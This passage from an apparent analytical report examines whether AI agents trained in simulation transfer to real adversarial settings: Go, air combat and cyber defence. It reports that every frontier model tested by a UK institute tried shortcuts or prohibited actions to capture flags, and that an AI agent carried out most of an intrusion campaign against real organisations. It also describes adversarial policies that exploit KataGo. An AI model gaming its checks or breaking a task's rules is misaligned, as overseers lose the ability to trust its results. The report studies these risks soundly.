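Randomisation also has drawbacks. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) reports that it often makes robots overly cautious, and *Point Bridge* (2026) that engineers spend a lot of effort choosing how widely to vary each setting. In Rizvi and Tomar's experiment, a policy trained across the whole plausible range of pendulums scored −749, hardly better than one trained on the wrong guess, even though the range included the true pendulum. The policy had to handle every pendulum and was mediocre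 at each, though too little training may explain part of the poor score. Randomising did help when the initial guess was badly wrong and nobody had taken any measurements.

Developers can also let the policy continue learning on the real system, but each trial takes time and may damage something, and the new training can erase what the policy learned in simulation. *World Models* (2026), a survey, cites a project in which simply continuing to train on real data often had this effect, so its developers froze parts of the network. For combat, Wiener's objection applies again, since nobody can stage enough real wars to learn from.

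The argument's second and third premises are therefore in tension, because the more work developers put into making a skill transfer, the less they save by training in simulation. Swift shows that transfer can take little work when the task is narrow and the engineers have access to the place where it will be performed, but few commanders can record practice flights over an enemy's territory.

### An opponent looks for the weak spot

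Unlike the wind, an opponent looks for the situations that a drone handles worst. Domain randomisation trains a policy to do well on average across many conditions, and a good average can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a policy wins in 990 of 1,000 equally likely situations and always loses in the other ten. It will win about 99% of random tests, but an opponent who can steer every fight into one of those ten situations will always beat it.

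In the simulation lemma, the opponent counts as part of the agent's environment, so the opponent's behaviour helps determine the transition probabilities. If the real opponent does things that the simulated one never did, e_P can be as high as 2, its maximum, however accurate the physics is. For this reason, Hicks and colleagues expect defenders trained against simplistic or predictable attackers to be brittle. Swift raced without any information about its opponent, and four of its ten losses were caused by collisions with the other drone.

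Exploitability measures this weakness. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is how much worse than the game's fair value a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^{*} - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

Here v* is the fair value, the average result that perfect play guarantees, and u(π, σ) is the average result of policy π against opponent σ.

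In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the fair value is 0. Consider a player who chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player wins 30% of rounds with scissors and loses 40% with rock, for an average of −0.1 points a round. The player would average 0 against an opponent who always plays rock, and 0.1 against one who always plays scissors. Always playing paper is therefore the opponent's best reply, so the player's exploitability is 0.1 points a round, or about 100 points over 1,000 rounds.

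Most tests would miss this weakness, because the player breaks even against a copy of itself and against an opponent who chooses at random. The opponent who finds it doesn't have to be good at the game. Someone who always plays paper would find it, but would lose every round to anyone who notices and plays scissors.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

This kind of weakness should be hard to find in programs that play the board game Go. The best ones are far stronger than any human, and they learned by self-play, which in an idealised form leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Go also lacks the usual sim-to-real gap, because a program trains on exactly the game it later plays.

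In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's internal workings, and it followed the normal rules during games.

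The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead when choosing moves, and it was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. The experimenters then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

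They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a deeper flaw. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo, which was running with enough lookahead to be much stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More lookahead helped only somewhat. With ten million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

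Both adversaries are weak at Go in general and lose to human amateurs, but they are well suited to beating one opponent. A Go expert on the team studied the game records, learned the ring trick and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a professional would almost never lose.

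### Attempts to fix the flaw

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trick was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of its games with a variation of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after much more of the special training, along with two others. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo met a series of new adversaries. In the other, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type was to blame. They trained new adversaries against all three, with these results:

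| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known losing positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known losing positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from an entirely new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. People can easily handle these once they know the idea, but each one was almost a new problem for the trained programs. Since the vision transformer had the flaw too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that practises only against a copy of itself never meets an opponent that can exploit a mistake they both make.

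The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096, and succeeding at higher settings required a different adversary that Tseng and colleagues had trained for longer. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the success rate of an attack on the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

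That last figure applies only to attacks the defender already knows about, so it favours the defender less than it seems to. An attacker needs only one new weakness, and the adversary with the 81% win rate used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it beat.

Whether real opponents could do the same depends on how much they can practise. In the experiments, the adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, with no limit on the number of games. An air force wouldn't give a rival a copy of its dogfighting agent, and an operator could keep retraining an agent while it was in use. Secrecy does help. When Wang and colleagues tried their adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. But their Go expert also beat one of those programs without a computer's help, so an attacker may be able to work out a public system's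 weakness and use the same idea against a secret one. Stolen software, captured hardware or many small probes could also give an opponent some practice.

### Does better training remove the problem?

Later work has found similar weaknesses in other games, though Go programs may be unusually fragile. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a policy earned 240 points when it played with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to find its weaknesses. It had learned to expect the two players to always move around each other clockwise. This matters within teams of agents as well as against enemies, because copies that practise together can learn to depend on habits that nobody else shares.

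More self-play can reduce exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a test of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, in which special opponents were trained against versions of the agent saved at different stages. These opponents did well against an early version but had more and more trouble as the agent's self-play continued. Training against a varied pool of opponents also helps. In a comparison in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. However, a specially trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against every policy in the comparison.

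The evidence from drone racing is more favourable to training against an opponent. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two simulated drones against each other, mainly rewarding them for passing gates and for finishing a lap first. The drones learned to fly fast, overtake and block without being specifically rewarded for it. Their policies transferred to real 32-gram drones more reliably than policies trained alone with a reward for progress towards the next gate, using the same simulator, randomisation and hardware. They also worked to some extent against opponents that weren't in their training.

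This comparison changes the reward as well as adding a rival, so the rival may not explain all of the improvement. It also concerns a different kind of transfer, because the drones had to cope with real air and motors but not with an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished policy. KataGo played in exactly the environment it was trained in, and it failed because a new opponent had been trained to beat it.

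Rivalry therefore speeds up training and may even help an agent cope with real physics, but it makes transfer less reliable once the real opponent can adapt. This weakens the premise of tolerable transfer most in the domains that, according to the argument, will reach deployment first, because opponents in combat, network defence and much of trading have a strong reason to look for flaws. An operator deciding whether to trust such an agent needs to know how hard it would be for an opponent to train something that beats it, which a high win rate against practice partners doesn't measure.

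## Air combat

In August 2020 a simulation-trained agent beat an experienced US fighter pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Such agents have since flown real fighters, some of them ordinary production aircraft, in mock combat in the United States and Sweden. As of December 2026, the best-documented programmes are still running supervised trials, the second stage of the deployment ladder.

### Five wins in a simulator

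The 2020 contest was the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the US military research agency DARPA ran to prepare for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and organised the events (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, each trained an agent to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one, close-range fights.

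The laboratory supplied practice opponents of increasing difficulty. The simplest flew straight and level. A scripted one chose prepared responses based on the state of the fight. The best learned by self-play against a pool of its older versions. Whenever the newest version won often enough, the system made the task slightly harder. DeMay and colleagues note that designers can instead give extra reward for good flying along the way, but that this tends to encourage unintended behaviour, like that of the toy dogfighter.

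The winning agent, Falco, came from Heron Systems, a small company. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Heron trained it for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, control methods and network designs. The article describes this training as billions of dogfights and also as the equivalent of 30 years' flying. These figures can't both be true, because 30 years is less than a billion seconds. Heron's own figure was at least 4 billion "training examples", which are more likely single control decisions than dogfights. At Falco's rate of about ten decisions a second, 4 billion decisions would take roughly 13 years of flying.

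The agents still improved quickly. At the first event, in November 2019, they struggled to fly the aircraft at all. By January, pilots recognised basic fighter manoeuvres in their flying. In the final, Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4, then won all five fights against an F-16 instructor with more than 2,000 flying hours, known only by the call sign Banger. Those five fights took about ten minutes in total.

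The simulator favoured Falco in its win over the fighter pilot Banger. Falco received perfect information about both aircraft, while Banger had to look around through a virtual-reality headset. Falco also never had to learn when to shoot, because the simulator had no gun to fire and instead deducted health from an aircraft whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of its opponent. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said this avoided having to teach the agent when to pull the trigger, because data on that is "really sparse".

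Falco did much of its damage in head-on attacks. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to "aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks". US training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and restrict head-on gun attacks to prevent collisions. The simulator didn't enforce these rules on either side, so Banger could take the same shots, and DARPA's programme manager told Aviation Week that both aircraft were breaking the rules "routinely". Banger was still at a disadvantage, because a pilot who has obeyed the rules for years is not comfortable in positions that might end in a collision. Banger thought the agent would exploit that discomfort. The rules wouldn't apply in a real war, so Falco's tactic could be an advantage there, but a real aircraft using it would also risk a collision.

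The five fights are weak evidence about whether Falco could be exploited, because Banger had only ten minutes to look for a weakness, far less practice than KataGo's adversaries had. Banger was still learning during the fights, which the event's rules prevented Falco from doing. In the last fight, Banger flew down towards the minimum permitted altitude and survived longer than before, but still lost. The tactic might have worked against earlier versions of Heron's agent, which had flown below the minimum in almost half of all defensive situations, a fault Heron had worked to remove before the final.

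### Into a real F-16

Agents from four ACE teams first flew a real aircraft in December 2022. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme had planned to try the agents on small drones first, and skipping that step saved a year or more. The flights used simulated opponents and weapons, and a safety pilot on board could take over. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

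In 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. The testers started with defensive flying and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The 2,000 feet is four times the minimum separation that both simulated F-16s had ignored in 2020. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

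The agent consistently beat human pilots in the simulator, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, its training there had not taught it "not to break the airplane" by exceeding its structural limits. If a simulated F-16 cannot break, an agent is rewarded for turns that would damage a real one. The developers added the limits before the live dogfights. The omission was easy to correct because engineers have numerical limits for the load an F-16 can take.

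The teams also learned to change the software quickly. Kohler counts more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights, and engineers sometimes loaded a new version from a laptop beside the aircraft or after takeoff. It isn't clear how many of these changes involved retraining the agent and how many were ordinary programming. If engineers repaired most faults by hand, the successful flights provide less evidence of how well the skill learned in simulation transferred.

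The Air Force has not said who won, and ACE's programme manager declined to give the results, citing classification. Outsiders therefore know that the agent flew safely, but not how well it fought or what, if anything, beat it.

### A production fighter in Sweden

The Swedish aircraft maker Saab considers fights beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors and missiles, the most critical part of air combat. In its Project Beyond, Saab put Centaur, an agent made by the German company Helsing, into a Gripen E, an ordinary production fighter. The Swedish state paid for the project. According to Nilsson's *AI on wings*, work began on 1 January 2025 and the first flight took place on 28 May. Each week Helsing trained a new version for three or four days, during which the agent gathered about 30 years of simulated flying, roughly 3,000 times faster than real time. Saab then tested each version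 in its Gripen simulators and told Helsing what to improve.

On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a human pilot. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the Gripen E's own sensors tracked the target and that a radar aircraft also sent data to each side. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs they cut off the command data to see whether the agent could manage without it.

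Nilsson, who heads Saab's advanced programmes, gives the result as "50/50". This is hard to interpret without the number of fights, and it can't be compared directly with Falco's 5–0 in 2020, because the agents and the type of combat were different. It is still more informative than the 2020 score, because Centaur had to work from real sensors and its human opponent flew a real aircraft, with the view and physical sensations that Banger lacked. Saab's chief innovation officer, who is also a test pilot, said that some pilots still had a chance against an AI-supported opponent but that this would "change fast". Saab has an interest in saying so, because it sells the Gripen and owns 5% of Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*.

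By November 2026 Saab had also flown its own agents on the Gripen E, again beyond visual range. They had accumulated millions of simulated flight hours, according to Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. Saab says the agents can assist a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside a crewed one. It has announced the flights but not the results, so there is no way to tell whether the extra training improved on "50/50".

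The premise that skills learned in simulation transfer tolerably well to the real world looks sound for manoeuvre. Less than six months passed between the start of Project Beyond and a flight in a certified aircraft. Neither the Swedish nor the American trials tested the harder part of the premise, that an agent still performs well after an opponent has had time to study it.

### American trials in 2026

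US programmes are removing the special conditions of earlier flights one at a time. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown an F-16 from the standard fleet, which engineers had converted under the VENOM programme without changing the jet's core software. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. The converted aircraft will be used in Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), a successor to ACE that aims at combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports that DARPA intends to move from single aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months.

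In April 2026, an agent flew the X-62A without the perfect information that Falco had. An infrared sensor on the aircraft tracked a real T-38 training jet, and the agent used the sensor's data to steer into position behind or around it. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, counts 27 such intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target. Ryan doesn't say how the developers trained this agent, so the flights are only indirect evidence about simulation. A parallel project tested safety rules that are supposed to keep any autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators, whatever the agent commands. Unlike the 2023 remedy, these rules don't depend on the agent having learned the limits.

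The agents' most likely route into service is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first of these jets (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Six other companies are competing to develop the software that flies them. In October an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to one of Anduril's FQ-44A drones in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

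Two FQ-44As manoeuvred together for the first time on 26 October, at a test range in Nevada, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). They flew in formation and practised tactics against enemy aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The aircraft used Hivemind, software made by the American company Shield AI.

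Hivemind only partly fits the definition of a simulation-trained agent. In its plans for using the software on a Navy target drone, Shield AI said it would combine reinforcement learning with expert systems, which follow rules written by people. A flight could therefore succeed more because of the rules than the learning. NAVAIR (2026) describes the Navy's own trials, in which target drones defended patrol areas against simulated enemies under the direction of a simulated F/A-18. The drones flew autonomously, but they had not necessarily learned to do so through training.

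### Is any such agent in service?

These programmes have not reached the third stage of the ladder, routine use with human approval. AI systems "routinely" fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, but those flights are tests. The Air Force wants more than 150 uncrewed jets by the end of the decade. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both types of jet have fired a real missile at a simulated target, Anduril's in July 2026 and General Atomics' in November, and that both are due to join another validation exercise in December. Such tests establish that a missile can leave the aircraft safely, but not that a learned agent chose to launch it.

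A simulation-trained agent may already be in military service somewhere. A secret programme, or one in a country that publishes less, could be further along than the American and Swedish programmes.

Attack drones that recognise targets with a camera are also called AI weapons, but their developers usually train an image-recognition network on pictures that people have labelled "tank" or "truck", not by trial and error in a simulator. If an army uses such drones every day, that is good evidence that it is willing to use AI weapons, but not that cheap simulation leads to early deployment. One aircraft can also use both kinds of learning, with a labelled-image network finding the target and a simulation-trained policy flying it there, in which case it matters which of the two caused a failure.

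### Who decides to fire

The trials differ more in who controlled the weapons than in how well the agents flew:

| Trial | Opponent | Stage | Decision to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Human pilot in a simulator | 1 | Nobody's: the simulator scored hits automatically |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | 2 | No real one: simulated weapons, safety pilot on board |
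| X-62A, 2023 | F-16s with human pilots | 2 | No real one: mock combat, safety pilots on board |
| Centaur on Gripen E, May–June 2025 | Gripen D with a human pilot | 2 | The pilot, on a cue from the agent; simulated weapons |
| X-62A, April 2026 | Real T-38 | 2 | No shots reported |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | None reported | 2 | Unclear; pilot on board can switch the agent off |
| Two FQ-44A drones, October 2026 | Unclear | 2 | Unclear |
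| Saab's own agents, November 2026 | Unclear | 2 | Unclear |

Centaur's trial is the clearest case of human approval. The agent flew the Gripen into position and signalled when to fire, and the pilot decided whether to do so. Saab chose this division of work, though the software doesn't require it. Nilsson's diagram of Centaur lists target engagement among its possible actions, along with navigation and communication. Moving from the third stage to the fourth could therefore take little more than a change of settings, if the operator's rules allowed it.

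How well the pilot's approval works as a check depends on what the pilot knows at that moment. The head of Saab's Gripen business told TWZ that the pilot remains the commander and that the agent frees "brain power" for other things. DARPA has the same aim for its own agents. But a pilot who gives more attention to other things knows less about the fight when the cue arrives. By then the agent has chosen the approach and the moment, and the pilot may have only a few seconds to disagree. A busy pilot who has come to trust the cues could easily start approving them without checking.

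ACE tried to build pilots' trust in the agent. Its researchers put sensors on pilots in training jets to detect physical signs of whether they trusted it, and the manager of the AlphaDogfight Trials said he would count the trials a success if they convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions. This had a practical purpose, since a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command had warned that pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless they were completely satisfied that they were safe to fly with. Some of the research tried to match trust to performance, but a pilot's confidence can rise with every smooth flight even if nobody has looked for the situation in which the agent fails.

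Senior officials also feel pressure to adopt the technology. After flying in the X-62A in 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said, "It's a security risk not to have it." His remark fits the premise that operators are willing to deploy these agents, but six years of trials since AlphaDogfight show that willing operators can still be slow to do so.

### What has a clear score

DARPA picked dogfighting because it suits learning in simulation. One of its directors called it "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well" and thought that machines were still a long way from handling battle management and strategy. A dogfight simulator contains only the agent's aircraft and an enemy aircraft, which makes manoeuvring a well-defined problem.

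Choosing whom to shoot is harder to score. Part of this decision has a correct answer, such as whether a distant contact is an enemy fighter or an airliner, but that answer may become clear only after a missile has been fired. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Developers can train an agent to recognise simulated airliners by labelling them and penalising the agent for hitting one. Whether it recognises real airliners depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces their radar signals, routes and radio use, and on whether an enemy tries to imitate them.

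Even a perfect simulator would leave open how certain the agent should be before it fires. Suppose a designer gives 10 points for shooting down an enemy fighter, takes away 100 for an airliner, and gives nothing for holding fire. If p is the probability that the contact is an enemy, firing has an expected reward of

$$10p - 100(1-p)$$

This is positive whenever p is above about 91%. If the designer takes away 1,000 points for shooting down an airliner, the agent should fire only when p is above 99%. Millions of practice fights can train the agent to apply either threshold efficiently, but they can't show which penalty is right. The threshold also protects people only if the agent estimates p accurately. If the agent were as overconfident about a disguised or unfamiliar aircraft as KataGo was about its ring of stones, its estimate would exceed both thresholds.

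Proportionality is even harder to score clearly. The law of war forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If an enemy bomber is above a town, shooting it down may drop wreckage on houses, but letting it pass may lead to deaths elsewhere. A simulator can estimate where the wreckage would fall but not the military value of destroying the bomber, and two conscientious commanders with the same estimates may decide differently.

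In the terms of verifier's law, the simulator supplies an objective truth for manoeuvre, a delayed and imperfect one for identification, and none for proportionality. An air force can still use an agent for manoeuvre and keep people responsible for identification and proportionality, which is roughly how Saab divided the work in 2025. This division is harder to maintain as trials move from dogfights to combat beyond visual range. The pilot can usually see the other aircraft in a dogfight, but at long range the pilot and the agent depend on the same sensor picture, so a person checking the agent's choice of target may have no independent way to tell that it is wrong. DARPA's outgoing programme manager said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI in the confusion of a real war.

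## Cyber operations

Academic researchers mostly train narrow policies to attack or defend simulated networks, while AI companies and government testers give agents built on general-purpose models copies of real software to work on. In the experiments published in 2026, the narrow policies ran on nothing more realistic than test networks of virtual machines. By then, an agent built on a general-purpose model had carried out most of an intrusion campaign against real companies and government agencies.

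### Inside a network simulator

A typical network simulator reduces a network to a set of computers, called hosts, and a map of which hosts can reach which others. A red agent attacks the network and a blue agent defends it. Some simulators add green agents, which represent ordinary users and set off false alarms as they work. The most abstract simulators run no real software. When the red agent tries to take over a host, the program looks up the chance of success, draws a random number and marks the host as compromised or safe.

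The blue agent sees only part of this, often a single bit per host that shows whether anyone has detected a break-in. It chooses from a short list of actions, such as scanning a host, cutting it off or restoring it from a clean copy. Hicks and colleagues give an example of typical rewards, in which the agent gets −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. If the −2 applies at every step, the agent loses 20 points by ignoring a compromised host for ten steps and only 1 by restoring it. The agent will therefore learn to restore hosts on slight suspicion, even if somebody is using them.

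One advantage of this approach over general models, according to Hicks and colleagues, is that a policy that learns only from its environment doesn't inherit human assumptions about how networks behave. Attackers often succeed by exploiting such assumptions. The policy still learns any errors in its simulator.

### From one simulator to another

A policy that has learned something general about networks should also work in a simulator that other people wrote. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested this in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* by training attacking policies in a simulator called CyberWheel and running them in other simulators without retraining. Because every simulator describes hosts and actions differently, they wrote a translator that puts the descriptions into a common format. In another version, they added a neural network that makes observations from the training and test simulators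 look alike to the policy.

| Version | Wins in CyberWheel, where it trained | Wins in NetSecGame, a similar simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translator and neural network | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Choosing actions at random won 0.2% of episodes in NetSecGame, so some skill clearly transferred. The neural network made the policy worse in CyberWheel and no better in NetSecGame. This shrank the gap between the two simulators from 51.7 points to 15.3, a result Saika and colleagues emphasise. The neural network was much more useful in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel. There, the policy won all 20 episodes with the network and none with the translator alone.

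These are all transfers from one simulation to another. For evidence about real machines, Saika and colleagues compared the mix of actions their policies chose with the mix chosen by a policy running on emulated machines. The mixes were similar, but an agent can choose a realistic mix of actions and still fail, and the researchers left win rates on emulated machines to future work. There is more direct evidence from 2021, when the developers of the CybORG simulator moved policies to a matching emulated network. The policies succeeded only 66% of the time, according to *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026).

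### A test on 37 machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions. The defenders trained for two million steps in a simulator and then defended a cyber range, a practice network that runs real operating systems and programs. The range had 37 virtual machines, while the comparable tests the researchers found had fewer than ten. An automated tool attacked the network for two hours at a time while simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait. The score added up penalties for machines that the attacker had compromised and machines that the defender had taken out of use.

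The researchers ran 134 of these episodes. They used a focused attacker, which ignored machines off its route to the payroll server, and an exploratory one, which roamed more widely. Five people with experience of reading security logs also did the defender's job. With the simulated employees at work, the average costs were as follows (lower is better):

| Defender | Focused attacker | Exploratory attacker |
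|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained policy | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Policy trained with false alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

People did far better than either trained policy. Having no defence at all also did far better against the focused attacker, because that attacker took few valuable machines while the policies accumulated penalties by responding to false alarms. Adding false alarms to the simulator helped a great deal, but not enough. In training, each possible sign of an attack had a 1% chance of being a false alarm at each step, compared with 3.3% on the range when the simulated employees were at work.

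Against the exploratory attacker, the better policy did outperform both the hand-written rule and no defence. But its results varied so much between episodes that its lead over no defence is uncertain, and the group had only five people. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the approach is promising but far from practical.

They also describe how easily a defender can appear to work. In some runs, they thought their agents were blocking the attack tool when it had actually malfunctioned. They discovered the fault only when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing, which also did very well.

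### Training on the network itself

Developers can try to avoid the problems with simulators by training without them. Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender called FOE-Dreamer directly on an emulated network of eight hosts running real services, with scripted users and attackers. The machines take time to reboot and log users in, so an episode lasted about eight minutes. Eight copies of the network running for three days can produce at most about 4,300 episodes. The illustrative dogfight simulator described earlier, which runs 12 million fights an hour, could produce that many in just over a second.

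To learn from so little experience, FOE-Dreamer builds a world model, a neural network that predicts how the real network will respond, and practices mostly on its predictions. It still depends on simulation, but it learns its simulator from the network it has to defend, so no engineer has to write one.

After three days of training, FOE-Dreamer's average loss was 48 against a cautious attacker that withdrew if it suspected a trap, and 38 against a bolder one. The corresponding losses were 102 and 76 for the better of two standard learning methods with the same training time, 138 and 88 for a hand-written defence, and 178 and 285 with no defence. FOE-Dreamer's world model separates the effects of ordinary users from those of the defender, and another component predicts the attacker's next move. Without these two features, its losses were 78 and 58, so a plain world model accounts for nearly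 half of its advantage over the better standard method.

The attack-prediction component learned from a record of the attacker's actions. A real intruder leaves no such record, so this part of the training would be hard to repeat on a company's network. Du and Kiekintveld also tested the defender only against the two scripted attackers it had trained with. The experiment shows that a defender can learn quickly on realistic machines, but not that it can handle an unfamiliar attacker or one that studies it.

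### Common mistakes in the research

*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, checking each for 11 mistakes. It found an average of 5.8 mistakes per paper and at least two in every paper. The papers came from leading venues or had many citations, so the mistakes aren't confined to obscure work. In 71.2% of the papers, the researchers did not clearly show that the policy had stopped improving before they ended training. Two-thirds of the papers did not properly examine how much results varied between training runs, and 40.9% used environments that were at least partly oversimplified.

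McFadden and colleagues then measured how much harm such mistakes can do. They trained a defender in a simulated network of 13 hosts, where it always moved before the attacker. It scored −17.2, where 0 is perfect. When the attacker moved first, the same defender scored −72.7. Real networks don't have turns, so their order is an arbitrary choice by whoever wrote the simulator.

Changing the attacker hurt performance even more. A defender trained against an attacker that headed straight for the most important server scored −19.0 against that attacker, but −104.1 against one that tried to take over the whole network on the way. A defender trained against both scored −40.2 and −79.2 respectively. It was less brittle, but did worse against each attacker than a defender trained only against that one. Domain randomisation had the same drawback in the pendulum experiment.

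These policies therefore face a sharp trade-off between how many training episodes a simulator can supply and how well the training transfers. An abstract simulator supplies millions of episodes with little computation, but a change as small as the order of turns can upset what a policy learns there. FOE-Dreamer's more realistic network could supply only a few thousand episodes.

### Real software as its own simulator

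Agents can train on exact copies of real programs, whereas a flight simulator only approximates an aircraft. A flaw that an agent finds in a copy of a mail server exists in every installation of the same version, although the settings on some installations may make it harmless. In terms of the simulation lemma, the transition error for a single program is close to zero. Developers can also run thousands of copies at once and reset them after every attempt.

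A computer can often score the result too, by checking whether the copied program crashes or whether a repaired program passes its tests. In many exercises the organisers hide a string of characters, called a flag, where the agent should be able to reach it only by completing the task.

General-model agents are well suited to this kind of practice because they read the same text as human administrators. Commands, error messages and manuals look the same on a test machine as on a real one, so these agents don't need a translator like the one Saika and colleagues wrote. They also start out knowing a good deal about common software.

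DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed how small the gap between simulation and real use can be. In the August 2025 final, teams entered automated systems that combined language models with conventional testing tools. The systems searched copies of widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws, which needed no transfer from simulation to reality because they were already in software that people were using.

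An automatic check can still reward an agent for breaking the rules, because obtaining a flag doesn't show how the agent got it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on five models that had to find flags under clear rules. All five tried shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions.

### The Zero Energy range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran those tests, also builds cyber ranges to measure how well models attack networks without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range so far, a mock research company with stronger security and no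 deliberately planted way in.

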